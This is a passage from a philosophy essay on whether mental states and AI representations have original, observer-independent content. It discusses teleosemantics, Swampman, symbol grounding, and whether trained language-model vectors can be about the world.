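Ruth Millikan looks at the system that *uses* the state, here the frog's system for catching prey. That system helped the frog's ancestors survive only when there was food where they snapped, so on her theory the state means that frog food is there. Karen Neander looks at the system that *produces* the state. Natural selection can favour a system for responding to something only if the system does respond to it. The frog's eyes and brain respond to size, darkness and movement but can't detect nutrients, so on her theory the state means that something small, dark and moving is there.

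| What the state represents | Snapping at a fly | Snapping at a lead pellet | Snapping at an experimenter's hand, after brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever causes it (simplest causal theory) | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Frog food (Millikan) | Correct | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Something small, dark and moving (Neander) | Correct | Correct | Mistaken |

Both versions allow for mistakes, which the simplest causal theory does not. Neander also has an answer to the problem about the retina. Selection favoured responding to certain patterns of light because this was a means of responding to small, dark, moving things, and not the other way round, so the content is the thing out in the world.

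The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Paul Pietroski's invented species, the kimu, for which Millikan's theory has a stranger result. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so each morning they climb a hill to watch the sunrise. The mutation spread only because this happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf this way and doesn't represent red at all. But the kimu would eagerly approach a red flag planted among the snorf, and might not recognise a snorf standing in front of them. Pietroski thinks they are simply looking for red things, and Neander's theory implies the same.

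Millikan's theory accounts better than Neander's for properties that can't be seen. A tortoise that heads for a plant may well represent it as food, although the plant's nutritional value doesn't affect the tortoise's eyes. Neander's theory covers only the contents of perception, so she would need to explain how an animal gets from those contents to the idea of food.

Fodor argued that selection can't determine which of these contents is the right one. If flies and small, dark, moving things always go together in a frog's habitat, then snapping at one is as useful as snapping at the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, so hearts were selected for pumping and not for the thumping noise that accompanies it. This reply doesn't settle the frog's case, because its ancestors caught food *by* responding to small, dark, moving things, and both the catching and the responding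 help to explain why they survived. Millikan and Neander therefore need their further conditions to choose between the two contents.

Perhaps nothing makes one of these choices right for the frog. Papineau thinks the content of such states is indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires. This indeterminacy doesn't make content observer-relative, any more than it did for the gate that computes both AND and OR. The frog's ancestors got fed by responding to small, dark, moving things, whatever anyone thinks about it, and that history limits what the state can be about.

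Searle's objection that functions depend on what we value applies here too. Supporters of teleosemantics answer that they need only a descriptive notion of function, which allows a thing to have a function it currently fails to perform. A pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin has malfunctioned in this sense, even if nobody minds. This notion is enough to distinguish correct states from mistaken ones, although Searle can reply that it isn't what he means by a norm.

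### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a molecule-for-molecule copy of himself that came into existence by pure chance. In the usual telling, lightning strikes a swamp and creates the copy, called Swampman, who walks home, greets Davidson's friends and makes what sound like witty remarks about philosophy. But he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so according to teleosemantics his brain states have no functions, and none of his thoughts are about anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues who want a scientific account of content, which found that this example was their main reason for not accepting teleosemantics.

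Some of our intuitions about Swampman need correcting anyway. He can't remember Davidson's childhood, because he wasn't there, and he is wrong when he thinks he is going home to his wife. Dretske tries to weaken the rest by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old car. The needle on the copy's "fuel gauge" doesn't move when the tank empties. It would be a mistake to call the gauge broken, though we may want to, because nobody designed it and nothing selected it to do anything. Dretske suggests that we make the same mistake about Swampman's thoughts.

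Millikan and Neander reply that a theory of content, like a theory of water, is about the real nature of something and doesn't have to fit every intuition. The liquid on Putnam's distant planet isn't water, however many people call it that. Similarly, Swampman might have something that only looks like thought. This is a fair reply if teleosemantics turns out to be the best theory of the thoughts that real people and animals have, but it can't be used to show that teleosemantics is the best theory.

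Consciousness makes the Swampman case harder. Many philosophers think that what someone feels at a given moment depends only on the state of their body at that moment. If so, Swampman can experience red. It would then seem to him that something red is there, and that experience is apparently about something. Dretske avoids the problem by denying that Swampman has experiences, which many people will find even harder to accept.

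The Swampman case is an objection to the idea that content depends on history, but not to the idea that content is observer-independent, because Swampman would lack a past whether or not anyone knew it. A neural network whose random starting weights happened to match those of a trained network would raise the same problem.

### Resemblance that the system uses

Content could depend on structure instead. The relations between the lines on a road map, for example, match the relations between the streets of a city. But matches like this are very easy to find. The order of five pebbles arranged by weight matches the order of five stations on a railway line, and also the order of the days from Monday to Friday. The pebbles don't represent the stations or the days, at least not until someone uses them to.

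Now suppose a toy car has a pin that runs along a slot in a card and steers the wheels. The card moves past the pin as the car goes forward. If the bends in the slot match the bends in the track, the car gets round without touching the sides. Here the match affects what happens, because the car will crash if we cut the slot differently.

The car also shows how a state whose content depends on structure can misrepresent. Robert Cummins distinguishes a representation's content from its *target*, the thing it is supposed to represent on a given occasion. The shape of the slot gives the card its content, and the target is whichever track the car is on. If we put the car on a track of a different shape, the card's content stays the same but no longer fits the target. Structure alone can't determine the target, because the same slot fits every track of that shape, just as Judy's photograph fits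 Trudy.

Nicholas Shea develops this idea with what he calls *exploitable* correspondences. Some cells in a rat's brain each fire when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so the connections between the cells match the layout of the rat's surroundings. Shea argues that this match matters only if the rat's brain uses it, for instance by running through a series of cells to choose a route to food. The relation between the cells has to affect what the brain does next, and the matching relation between places has to help explain how the rat succeeds at a task that evolution or learning has shaped it to perform.

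Requiring a system to use a resemblance rules out trivial resemblances, much as Chalmers's requirements ruled out trivial implementations of computations. An arbitrary mapping from pebbles to stations is easy to invent, but it doesn't make the pebbles guide anything. If the rat's brain itself uses the match, its content doesn't depend on an observer. It is less clear whose use matters for the toy car, because the car steers by the card without any help, but a person made the card for that purpose.

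### Role in reasoning

Ned Block has defended *conceptual role semantics*, the view that a state's content depends on how it interacts with other states, with perception and with action. For example, suppose someone is disposed to accept both P and Q if they accept "P # Q", and to accept "P # Q" if they accept P and Q separately. It is then very natural to say that # means "and".

But swapping true and false turns an AND gate into an OR gate, and swapping acceptance and rejection has a similar effect here. Someone who *rejects* "P or Q" is disposed to reject P and to reject Q, just as someone who accepts "P and Q" is disposed to accept both. So the pattern of transitions between states makes # mean "and" only if the states are acceptances rather than rejections. The rest of the states' role, including their effect on action, may settle which they are. If I want milk and accept that there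 is some in the fridge, I go to the fridge, and if I reject it, I don't.

If Burge is right, the duplicates on the two planets have thoughts that differ in content but play the same part in their reasoning, so content can't consist only of a thought's role inside the head. Block responds by dividing meaning into two factors. One is the thought's role inside the head, which the duplicates share, and the other is its relation to the world, which we still need a causal or historical theory, or something like it, to explain. Swampman would share the first factor with Davidson, which may partly explain why we are reluctant to say that Swampman's states mean nothing.

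It is also unclear which transitions determine a state's content. If all of them do, then someone who learns that whales are mammals changes what they mean by "whale", and two people who disagree about anything to do with whales can't have quite the same belief about them. If only some do, there has to be a basis for selecting them, and if that basis is the theorist's judgment, the content depends on an observer even though the causal roles don't.

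### The coin machine in Panama

Dennett thinks the search for original content is misguided. He argues for this with the "two-bitser", a vending machine that can't distinguish American quarters from Panamanian quarter-balboas. When it accepts a quarter in the United States, it goes into a state that we might describe as meaning "quarter here". If a metal slug puts it in that state, it has made a mistake.

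Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. A quarter-balboa puts it into the same physical state as before, but accepting one is no longer a mistake, and accepting an American quarter now is, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett says that if the local soft-drink company chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, it is already correct to accept the first one. If the machine arrived by accident, the state means nothing until someone puts it to use. He thinks there is no deeper fact about what the state really means.

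Fodor and Searle can agree with all this, because they think that machines have only derived content. Dennett's next example is meant to make it harder to treat people as different from machines in this respect. In it, you want to live in the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen and build a giant robot to protect you until 2401. Since you can't supervise it, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make plans and negotiate with other robots. It may even develop goals that conflict with yours. If artefacts have only derived content, so does this robot, however clever it is, because you built it to serve your purposes.

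But Dennett argues that we are in the same position as the robot. On Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, organisms are machines that natural selection has built to preserve their genes. If the robot's content derives from its builder's purposes, then ours derives from the "purposes" of our genes, which are only as-if purposes. So either our own content is derived, or the distinction between original and derived content isn't worth keeping.

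Jafarov replies that Dennett uses "derived" in two senses. The content of a sentence derives from people who already have thoughts and who give the sentence a meaning. Genes don't mean anything by us or interpret us, so our thoughts derive from them only in the sense that evolution produced brains capable of having those thoughts.

This reply works for original content as defined in the first section. If natural selection gave the frog's state its content, no one had to interpret the frog for the state to have it. Dennett's example counts against the stronger idea that the content of our thoughts depends only on what we are like inside. But the thought experiment about water already cast doubt on that idea, and original content doesn't require it.

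In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), Aizawa and Adams find four claims in Dennett's discussion: that humans lack original content, that they have only derived content, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original content doesn't exist. They argue that he establishes none of these for thoughts. The claims also don't fit together well, since we can hardly have *only* derived content if there is no distinction between derived and original. Menary (2010) objects that Adams and Aizawa have no theory of how thoughts get original content, and questions whether the distinction matters for cognition. Adams and Aizawa can criticize Dennett without such a theory, but they would need one to make a positive case for original content.

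Dennett still has a good point that if selection gives our states their content, there may be no fact about exactly what some of them mean, as there may be none for the frog. He also makes it harder to treat machines as a special case. Dretske told him that an artefact could in principle acquire original content through learning, though it couldn't have any when first built. On that view, the robot may have thoughts of its own by 2401, even though it is an artefact.

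### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan accepts that the brain contains representational vehicles, but not that they have everyday contents in their own right. Orlandi, reviewing Egan's book for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, uses Marr's theory of vision as an example. For Egan, the mathematical function that the visual system computes is part of the theory, and she calls it *mathematical content*. *Cognitive content*, such as "there is an edge here", is a gloss that helps us see how the computation contributes to vision. The same kind of state might represent a fly in one system and something else, or nothing, in another.

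The gloss lets us say whether a state is accurate. But Egan (2026), in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, holds that mental states have meaning and accuracy conditions only relative to such a gloss, which theorists justify partly by how well it serves their explanatory purposes. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience: A Defence of the Explanatory Role of Content* illustrates this with the fusiform gyrus, a brain region that responds to faces. Activity there also varies with other things, and on Egan's view scientists choose "face" as its content because that best suits what they want to communicate. The article replies that in some areas of cognitive science, content is part of the theory and not just a way of presenting it.

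Egan's view fits much of the evidence about frogs. A biologist who studies feeding may prefer to say that the frog sees food, while one who studies the retina may prefer to say that it sees a small dark shape, and neither has to be wrong. Egan's view is harder to apply to the biologists themselves. Their purposes are about something, and so are the glosses they give. If those contents also exist only relative to a gloss, someone else has to supply that gloss, and the regress of interpreters returns. Egan could say that a gloss doesn't need a glosser whose thoughts have content in any deeper sense. That reply leaves open how a gloss differs from a series of marks or noises.

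Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question whether realism about vehicles fits with pragmatism about content. A related difficulty is that if the mathematical content includes the numbers that a calculator's voltages stand for, it seems to depend on how we label the voltages. If it includes only the pattern that stays the same when we swap the labels, it is observer-independent but hardly content.

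Egan also can't accept the view that content determines what a system computes. Shagrir points out that if it did, and content were only a gloss, computation would be partly a gloss too. So Egan's position requires that what a system computes not depend on its everyday content.

### Meaning without computing, and computing without meaning

The bacteria with magnets are a plausible case of content without computation. On Millikan's theory, the magnets represent the direction in which there is less oxygen, because earlier bacteria survived by following magnets that pointed that way. They misrepresent it when someone holds a bar magnet nearby. But a magnet that swings into line with a field isn't carrying out an algorithm, at least not in any sense that would interest a computational theorist, and the bacteria only have to move in the direction it points.

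For the opposite case, suppose that the lightning in the swamp produces a pocket calculator instead of a philosopher. Its parts affect one another exactly as an ordinary calculator's do, so on Chalmers's account it carries out the same computation. If a falling branch happens to press 3, +, 4 and =, the circuit goes through the usual steps. But nobody has ever used this calculator, nothing has selected or trained it, and its voltages don't guide it through any task. On a causal, teleosemantic or use-based theory, none of its states means seven. (A supporter of the mechanistic account might deny that it computes either, because it has no function.)

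Conceptual role semantics is the theory most likely to link computation to content. If a state's causal role were enough for some of its content, a machine with a sufficiently rich organisation would have that content whatever the machine's origin. Even then, Block's second factor would require something more than computation.

Content can therefore be observer-independent even if the labels 0 and 1 are not. A biologist can record the firing of the frog's nerve cell as 1 and its silence as 0, or do it the other way round. The choice changes what the biologist writes down, but not what makes the cell fire, what the frog does next, or how its ancestors got food, which are the facts that determine content on the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Neander. Even if Searle is right that nothing is a 1 until someone treats it as one, it doesn't follow that the cell's firing can be about a fly only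 if someone treats it that way.

The two questions are less independent for people who accept Fodor's slogan that there is no computation without representation. On their view, the swamp calculator wouldn't compute, and as Colombo notes, a brain without representations wouldn't either, though the bacteria could still represent.

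## Whether programmed symbols and learned vectors differ in content

On most of these theories, what a state is about depends on how it came to exist and what it does. Symbolic programs and neural networks usually differ in both ways. A programmer chooses a program's symbols and writes the rules for using them, whereas training shapes a network's vectors without anyone deciding what they stand for. So one kind of system might have original content while the other has none.

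### A symbol called MOTHER

Suppose a program for family trees stores the expression MOTHER(ANN, BOB). It also has rules that nobody has more than one mother, that a chain of mothers never loops, and that every mother is female. The program can infer that Ann is female and reject a second mother for Bob. Anyone who looks at its memory will naturally take MOTHER to be about mothers.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned in 1976 against trusting such names. In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he complains about researchers who call the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. He thinks they should call it G0034 and see whether they can still convince anyone that it has something to do with understanding. *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a program that links the token HAPPINESS to the token STATE-OF-MIND to record that happiness is a state of mind. If we rename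 the second token G1073, the program works as before but looks much less impressive.

If we scramble all the names in the family program, its memory contains G7(K1, K2), and its rules mention only G7 and G8, where G8 is the new name for FEMALE. The rules still exclude some interpretations. G7 can't mean "sibling", because if Ann is Bob's sibling then Bob is Ann's, and the rules forbid a chain that leads back to Ann. But K1 and K2 could be folders on a computer, and G7 could mean "directly contains". This interpretation satisfies the rules because no folder sits directly inside two others, no chain of folders leads back to the first, and every folder that contains another is a G8 if G8 means "not empty".

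More rules would exclude the folders, but it is hard to see how rules alone could exclude everything except mothers. If the people on Putnam's distant planet have mothers, the rules would fit those mothers just as well.

McDermott's test shows that G7 gets no content of its own from the English word, but it leaves open whether G7 gets content some other way. The cells in a frog's brain have no labels, for example, and renaming them in a textbook wouldn't change what their firing is about.

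### The dictionary and the maternity ward

In 1990 Stevan Harnad turned this worry into a general problem, which he called the *symbol grounding problem*. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes his question of how a program's symbols could have a meaning that isn't "just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad compared the program's situation to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition would lead you only to more Chinese words, so you would never find out that any of them meant "horse".

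His solution was to connect some symbols to non-symbolic representations. Some of these would preserve the look or sound of things, and others would pick out the features that members of a category share. A system that could recognise horses and stripes in this way could learn "zebra" from a description.

Early symbolic programs had no such connections. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which he developed at MIT from 1968, followed instructions such as "pick up a big red block". But its blocks were simulated, so its symbols were connected only to other data in the same computer.

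We can improve on this by connecting the family program to a scanner and a door. Suppose a maternity ward puts matching wristbands on each mother and her baby. The scanner reads them and stores G7(K1, K2), and the ward's door opens for someone carrying a baby only if the two bands match. G7 now depends on who gave birth to whom, and it controls the door. If a nurse mixes up two wristbands, the program has a false record, whatever we call the symbol. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) likewise suggests that sensors and effectors can causally connect a machine's symbols to the world.

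According to *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025), Searle holds that the man in the Chinese Room wouldn't understand Chinese even if the room had cameras and microphones, since these would only bring him more symbols. But this objection is about understanding. On the causal and teleosemantic theories, G7 could be about mothers even though nothing in the ward understands what a mother is.

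The more serious difficulty is that although the ward program has the right connections, its content still seems to depend on what people currently use it for. People installed the system to keep babies safe. If the hospital decided to use the same wristbands to match babies with their nurses, the old entries might count as mistakes, as Dennett's coin machine would make mistakes in Panama.

A rich role in reasoning may be nearly enough to make a program's symbol mean "and", because logical words don't stand for things in the world. A symbol that means "mother" also needs some connection to actual mothers, because the word refers to people.

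### How training shapes a vector

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, begins with no rules about mothers. Engineers divide text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and give each token an initially random list of numbers. The network combines the lists for the tokens it has received and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A learning algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the network's weights and the lists to make that token more probable. Engineers repeat this over an enormous amount of text.

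The words "mother" and "mum" are often followed by the same words, such as "gave birth", so adjustments that improve predictions after one tend to improve them after the other, and the two words' vectors move closer together. Differences between vectors can also carry information that no one programmed in. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) give the example that the step from "France" to "Paris" is similar to the step from "Japan" to "Tokyo".

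McDermott's test makes no difference to such a network. If each word is a single token and we replace each word throughout the training text with its own nonsense string, training would go just as before, because the network receives only a number that identifies each token.

The structure left after the scrambling is far richer than the three rules about G7. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (Eichholtz, 2023) discusses Anders Søgaard's proposal to use this structure to solve the grounding problem. A model trained on images also has vectors, and there is evidence that their arrangement can match the arrangement of a language model's word vectors. If the match is close enough, one could compare the two arrangements to work out which nonsense string goes with pictures of dogs.

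This would be impressive decoding, and it shows that text contains a lot of information about the world. But the person comparing the two shapes uses the match, and the language model may not. Such a match also has the same limitation as Judy's photograph, because it fits anything with the same structure. It could help determine what the vectors are about, but only together with their history or use.

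Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that networks represent things differently from programs. In a program, a single token stands for coffee wherever it occurs. In the networks Smolensky described, many nodes each respond to some small feature, and the concept is a pattern across them that varies with context. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves something like "brown liquid touching porcelain". Doing the same with a can of coffee might leave "brown granules". Both patterns represent coffee, but no part appears in every representation of coffee the way the token does in a program.

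Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in the same year that such networks can't explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that a network whose parts recombine like words merely implements a symbolic system, and that any other network leaves the connection between the two thoughts unexplained. The dispute continues over language models, and Goldstein and Levinstein cite arguments on both sides. It matters for Fodor's version of the computational theory, but it concerns how contents combine rather than whether states have content. A system could have recombinable symbols that are about nothing, as the family program may, and the frog's state can be about a fly without recombining with anything.

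### Five kinds of grounding

Harnad posed the grounding problem for symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023 preprint, revised journal version 2026) that it also applies to vectors. If a model receives only text, it is unclear how its vectors could be about dogs and not just about the word "dog". The paper distinguishes five things that people have meant by "grounding".

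| Kind of grounding | What it connects a representation of dogs to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Inner images of dogs, or of stroking one |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | A store of facts about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, which leaves open what the second one is about. They think Harnad's own solution fails for this reason. An inner image of a dog may help a system use the word "dog", but something still has to make the image an image of dogs.

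Harnad replied to the preprint on his blog in *Vector Grounding?* (2023). He agrees that the problem is about connecting words to the things they refer to, but says that the connection consists in being able to recognise and handle those things. He estimates that someone who had grounded about a thousand words in this way could learn the rest of the dictionary from definitions, but those thousand can't be learned from words alone. He argues that a blind person can learn a great deal about colours from what sighted people say because the blind person has already grounded enough other words in experience. A language model, in his view, has grounded none, and turning words into vectors doesn't help because vectors are symbols too.

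### When a model trained on text could qualify

Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions from mainstream theories of content. A state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have acquired the function of carrying that information through a history of selection, which can include learning.

They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. People write about dogs partly because of what dogs do, so the text that shapes a language model carries information about dogs. Even the text's form may reflect the world, as when the order of the verbs in "I came, I saw, I conquered" matches the order of the events. The model's connection to the world is indirect, but so are many of the connections people have. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have told them about it.

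Harnad would answer that these people have grounded other words directly. This is a real difference, and in a later blog post Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a language model's complete dependence on others is unlike anything in biology. But it isn't obvious why each system has to ground a thousand words for itself. If information about dogs reaches a state through a chain of writers, the information is there whether or not anyone interprets the state. Harnad's requirement seems more plausible as a condition for words to mean something *to* the system, which is closer to understanding.

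The second condition is harder to meet, because a language model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and whether it succeeds depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this task the model's *proximate function*. They argue that the model's states can also have *ultimate functions* that involve the world, either because these help it predict the next token or because of further training.

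Their main argument concerns further training. After a model has learned to predict text, engineers usually train it to give better answers. In a simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more true statements and fewer falsehoods. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the chosen answers more likely. If a state helps to produce true answers about uranium because it carries information about uranium, training preserves it for that reason. The state then has a function it can fail to perform. An occasional false answer is a mistake because of that function, and doesn't show that the state lacks content.

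One critic, Jumbly Grindrod, thinks it would be odd for such a minor procedure to determine whether a model's states have content, since most of the model's abilities come from the earlier training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that ability and content are separate, since a simple animal can have states with content and a system with impressive outputs may have none.

They argue more tentatively that predicting text is sometimes enough. The same fact can be described in many ways, such as "Ann is Bob's mother", "Bob is Ann's son" and "Ann gave birth to Bob". A network that keeps track of the fact can predict many sentences without memorising each one, so training tends to favour states that track such facts. Their best example is a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found states in it that match the position on the board and affect the moves it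 predicts.

Suppose a model receives only the earlier training but by chance ends up with exactly the same weights as one that has also learned from judges. Coelho Mollo and Millière think some states in the second model would have content that the same states in the first would lack. This is the Swampman problem again, and people who found the verdict on Swampman hard to accept will find this one hard to accept too.

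Cameras and robot bodies also matter less than one would expect. The SayCan robot uses a language model to break an instruction into steps, which a separate system carries out. The language model isn't trained on whether the robot succeeds, so the model's states gain no new functions. In more recent robots, such as those that run Google's Gemini Robotics models, a single network learns to turn images and instructions into movements. Training preserves some of that network's states partly because they help the robot pick things up. This comes close to what Harnad asked for, but Coelho Mollo and Millière value it for the training history and don't require it.

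### One theory at a time

Goldstein and Levinstein don't rely on a single theory. They take five conditions from several theories and argue that language models meet each one.

1. The model's internal states carry information about the world.
2. These states affect what the model does.
3. The model reasons with them in roughly the way people reason.
4. Relations among the states match relations among the things they represent.
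5. Something like natural selection produced them.

For the first two, they cite experiments in which researchers read information off a model's activations and then change them to see what happens. For the third, they mention a study in which Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick asked GPT-4 whether various objects counted as mops or pencils. Like people, it gave more weight to an object's physical structure and how someone used it than to what its maker had intended.

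Their evidence for the fourth condition includes a study of GPT-3, which learned only from text. Roma Patel and Pavlick gave it grids of zeros containing a single 1, each labeled with the direction of the 1. After examples that covered only north and east, it could also name south and west. It could do so even when the researchers rotated the whole scheme, so it can't simply have memorized which words go with which positions. This suggests that its states for the four directions stand in the right relations to one another, and that it can use those relations once a few examples connect the states to positions in the grid.

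Natural selection works on random mutations, while a learning algorithm changes weights in a direction that reduces error. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that both processes preserve what works, and that this preservation gives a state its function. This seems right, because we can explain why a weight has its present value partly by what it contributed, whether the useful change arose by chance or by calculation.

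They also answer the worry that cats never directly cause anything in a language model. Cats cause text about cats, which affects the model. A theory of content can't require direct causes anyway. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, but neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

Together, these points make it hard to say that language models fail some well-known test that brains pass. But a system can meet a few conditions from each of several theories without meeting all the conditions of any one, and the theories can disagree about what a state represents, as they did about the frog. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open exactly what language models represent and whether the models have beliefs and desires. They also allow that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree.

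Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue differently in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), starting from *externalism*, the view that content depends partly on things outside the thinker, as in Burge's version of the story about water. Saul Kripke, for example, held that a name refers to a person because a chain of speakers leads back to the occasion when someone first used it for them. Cappelen and Dever propose to keep what is essential in such theories and drop what is specific to humans. If a network that scores loan applications gives Lucie a high-risk score, the score may be about her because of how her data reached the network, even if nothing in the network resembles a human speaker's intention to refer to her.

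This avoids the mistake of denying content to a machine just because it is unlike us inside. But it is hard to decide which features are merely human. In Kripke's account, each speaker in the chain intends to use the name for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. If that intention is essential, removing it removes what made the name refer.

According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Cappelen and Dever later argue more directly that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. This argument will persuade only those who already accept that the outputs *are* answers and suggestions, and someone who shares McDermott's worry could say that "answer" is another wishful name.

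### Whether training only passes on our purposes

Engineers choose the training text and decide what counts as success. One reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post objects that meaning therefore still enters the system from outside, through these engineers and the people who write the text and interpret the outputs.

Of these three contributions, only interpretation makes content derived in the sense used here. People bred bloodhounds to follow scents, and they set that objective by choosing which dogs would have puppies. But when a bloodhound smells a fox, its perception is about the fox whether or not a breeder interprets it that way. The breeder may know nothing about the dog's brain. If all breeders decided tomorrow that bloodhounds were for detecting drugs, the dog would still be smelling a fox.

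We can distinguish the maternity ward's program from a trained network by the same question, whether a state's content would change if people changed their minds about it while its history and effects stayed the same. The content of the ward's records probably would change, but the content of a state that training preserved because it carried information about uranium wouldn't, since a change of mind today can't alter what the training rewarded.

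But the line between programmed symbols and learned vectors isn't sharp, because programmers also select rules when they test their programs and throw away the ones that don't work. Another reader, Wojciech Kryszak, asks how a language model differs from a simple controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a steady temperature, since people adjust the controller until it works. On the theory that selection gives states their content, the two may differ only in degree. If someone keeps a setting because it makes an inner state follow the temperature, there is some reason to say that the state is about temperature. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject the theory, but it would be inconsistent to accept it for networks and reject it for ovens merely because ovens are simple.

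### Whether training selects for facts about text

Many texts say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false. When a model learns to predict such texts, the algorithm rewards it for predicting the false statement wherever it occurs. At this stage of training, the state of the world matters only if it affects the text, whereas the frog's ancestors got nothing to eat when there was no food in front of them.

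A defender can reply that tracking the world may still be the best way to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein note that knowing some physics would help to predict the next word in a physics textbook. This is plausible, and it explains how a state could have an ultimate function that involves the world. But where a text misdescribes the world, training rewards predicting what the text says. Training therefore provides weaker support for content about the world than for content about what people write.

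The Othello example doesn't settle the matter, because the list of moves determines the position on the board. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves compare the rules of Othello to a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others. A state that tracks the board may therefore be tracking a complicated feature of the text.

Training on the judges' choices does better, since judges who know about the Great Wall will reward the true answer, but judges who share the mistake will reward the false one. A sceptic can therefore say that the resulting states have the function of tracking what judges believe. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

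The sceptic's alternative still gives the model's states content about something outside the model, since they represent what judges believe, and that doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the model. So the objection concerns *what* the states represent, like the dispute over whether the frog represents food or small, dark, moving things. We can also reduce the ambiguity by changing the training. Judges may be wrong about whether a program works, but a model that learns from running the program gets no reward unless the program passes the tests. Similarly, a robot that learns by picking up cups gets no reward if the cup stays on the table.

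A modern language model's states therefore probably differ in what they represent, depending on how the model learned them. Some may be about wording, others about what people think, and others about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that some may represent features of the world for which we have no concept, because training can preserve a state that tracks a useful feature even if we have never thought of it.

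### Whether numbers are a human alphabet

A chip usually stores an activation of 0.6 as a pattern of 16 or 32 binary digits. Engineers agreed on the format, floating point, which sets which digits give the number's sign, size and precision. Lerchner could therefore object that a neural network is made of human symbols and that training merely rearranges them.

The case for saying that the network represents dogs doesn't depend on what makes a pattern of voltages mean 0.6. Nothing in the chip does, and that content is probably derived. But if engineers invented a new number format and rebuilt the arithmetic circuits to match, each pattern would have the same effects on later ones as the pattern it replaced, and the model would produce the same text. The choice of format is like a biologist's choice to record a nerve cell's firing as 1 or as 0, which makes no difference to what the cell represents.

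One physical state can also have content at two levels. If a bird weaves strips of newspaper into its nest, the words on the paper have meaning only because people read them, but the nest holds eggs whether or not anyone can read. Similarly, a voltage pattern might have the derived content 0.6 and also belong to a larger pattern that is about dogs regardless of how anyone interprets it.

This reply doesn't prove that the larger pattern is about dogs. It applies equally to symbolic programs, whose symbols are also voltages. If the human origin of the digits doesn't prevent a vector from having original content, the human origin of the letters M-O-T-H-E-R can't prevent a symbol from having it.

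### Learned symbols and handmade vectors

We usually compare symbols that someone wrote with vectors that a network learned, which makes it easy to exaggerate the difference between programs and networks. In the thirteen-variable network described earlier, however, Geiger and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so no training gave the activations the function of tracking whether two faces match. The network's states are vectors, but there is no more reason to attribute original content to them than to G7.

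Suppose a robot stores symbolic rules and revises them. Whenever its camera picks out a new group of similar objects, the robot creates a meaningless token, such as G12, and tries out rules containing it. It keeps the rules that help it avoid running out of power and deletes the others. If a rule to approach anything marked G12 survives because those things are nearly always power sockets, then G12 carries information about sockets, guides the robot to them and persists because it does so. G12 is not a vector, but it meets both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions, which they say apply to any AI system.

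On causal, teleosemantic and use-based theories, then, the format of a state doesn't by itself determine whether it has original content. Format can affect what a system can learn. Training has proved far easier with continuous weights than with symbolic rules, because a small change in a weight usually has a small effect that an algorithm can measure. This practical advantage is the main reason the best candidates for original content among today's machines are networks. Fodor would add that format determines which thoughts a system can combine. But if the symbol G12 and a trained vector both lead a robot to a socket, and both persist because they do so, there is no good reason to say that only one of them is about sockets.

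## What evidence bears on whether an AI system represents something

We know what the robot's symbol G12 tracks and does because we made the robot up, but researchers have to find this out by experiment for a state in a real network. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, works out how to test three conditions that many philosophers accept. A state represents a property of the system's input if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the state could in principle be wrong.

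| Criterion | Experiment | Result that counts against representation |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe (a small program) to read the property off the activations | No probe beats a suitable baseline |
| Use | Remove the information and leave everything else alone | The output stays as good as before, or gets worse in some unrelated way |
| Possible error | Find a case where the system fails, and set the state to the true value | The failure remains |

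Harding sees the criteria as building blocks that supporters of different theories of content can develop in their own ways, rather than as a complete definition.

### What a probe can show

Suppose we want to know whether a network's activations carry information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. We record the activations for thousands of sentences, train a probe to predict "singular" or "plural" from them, and test the probe on new sentences.

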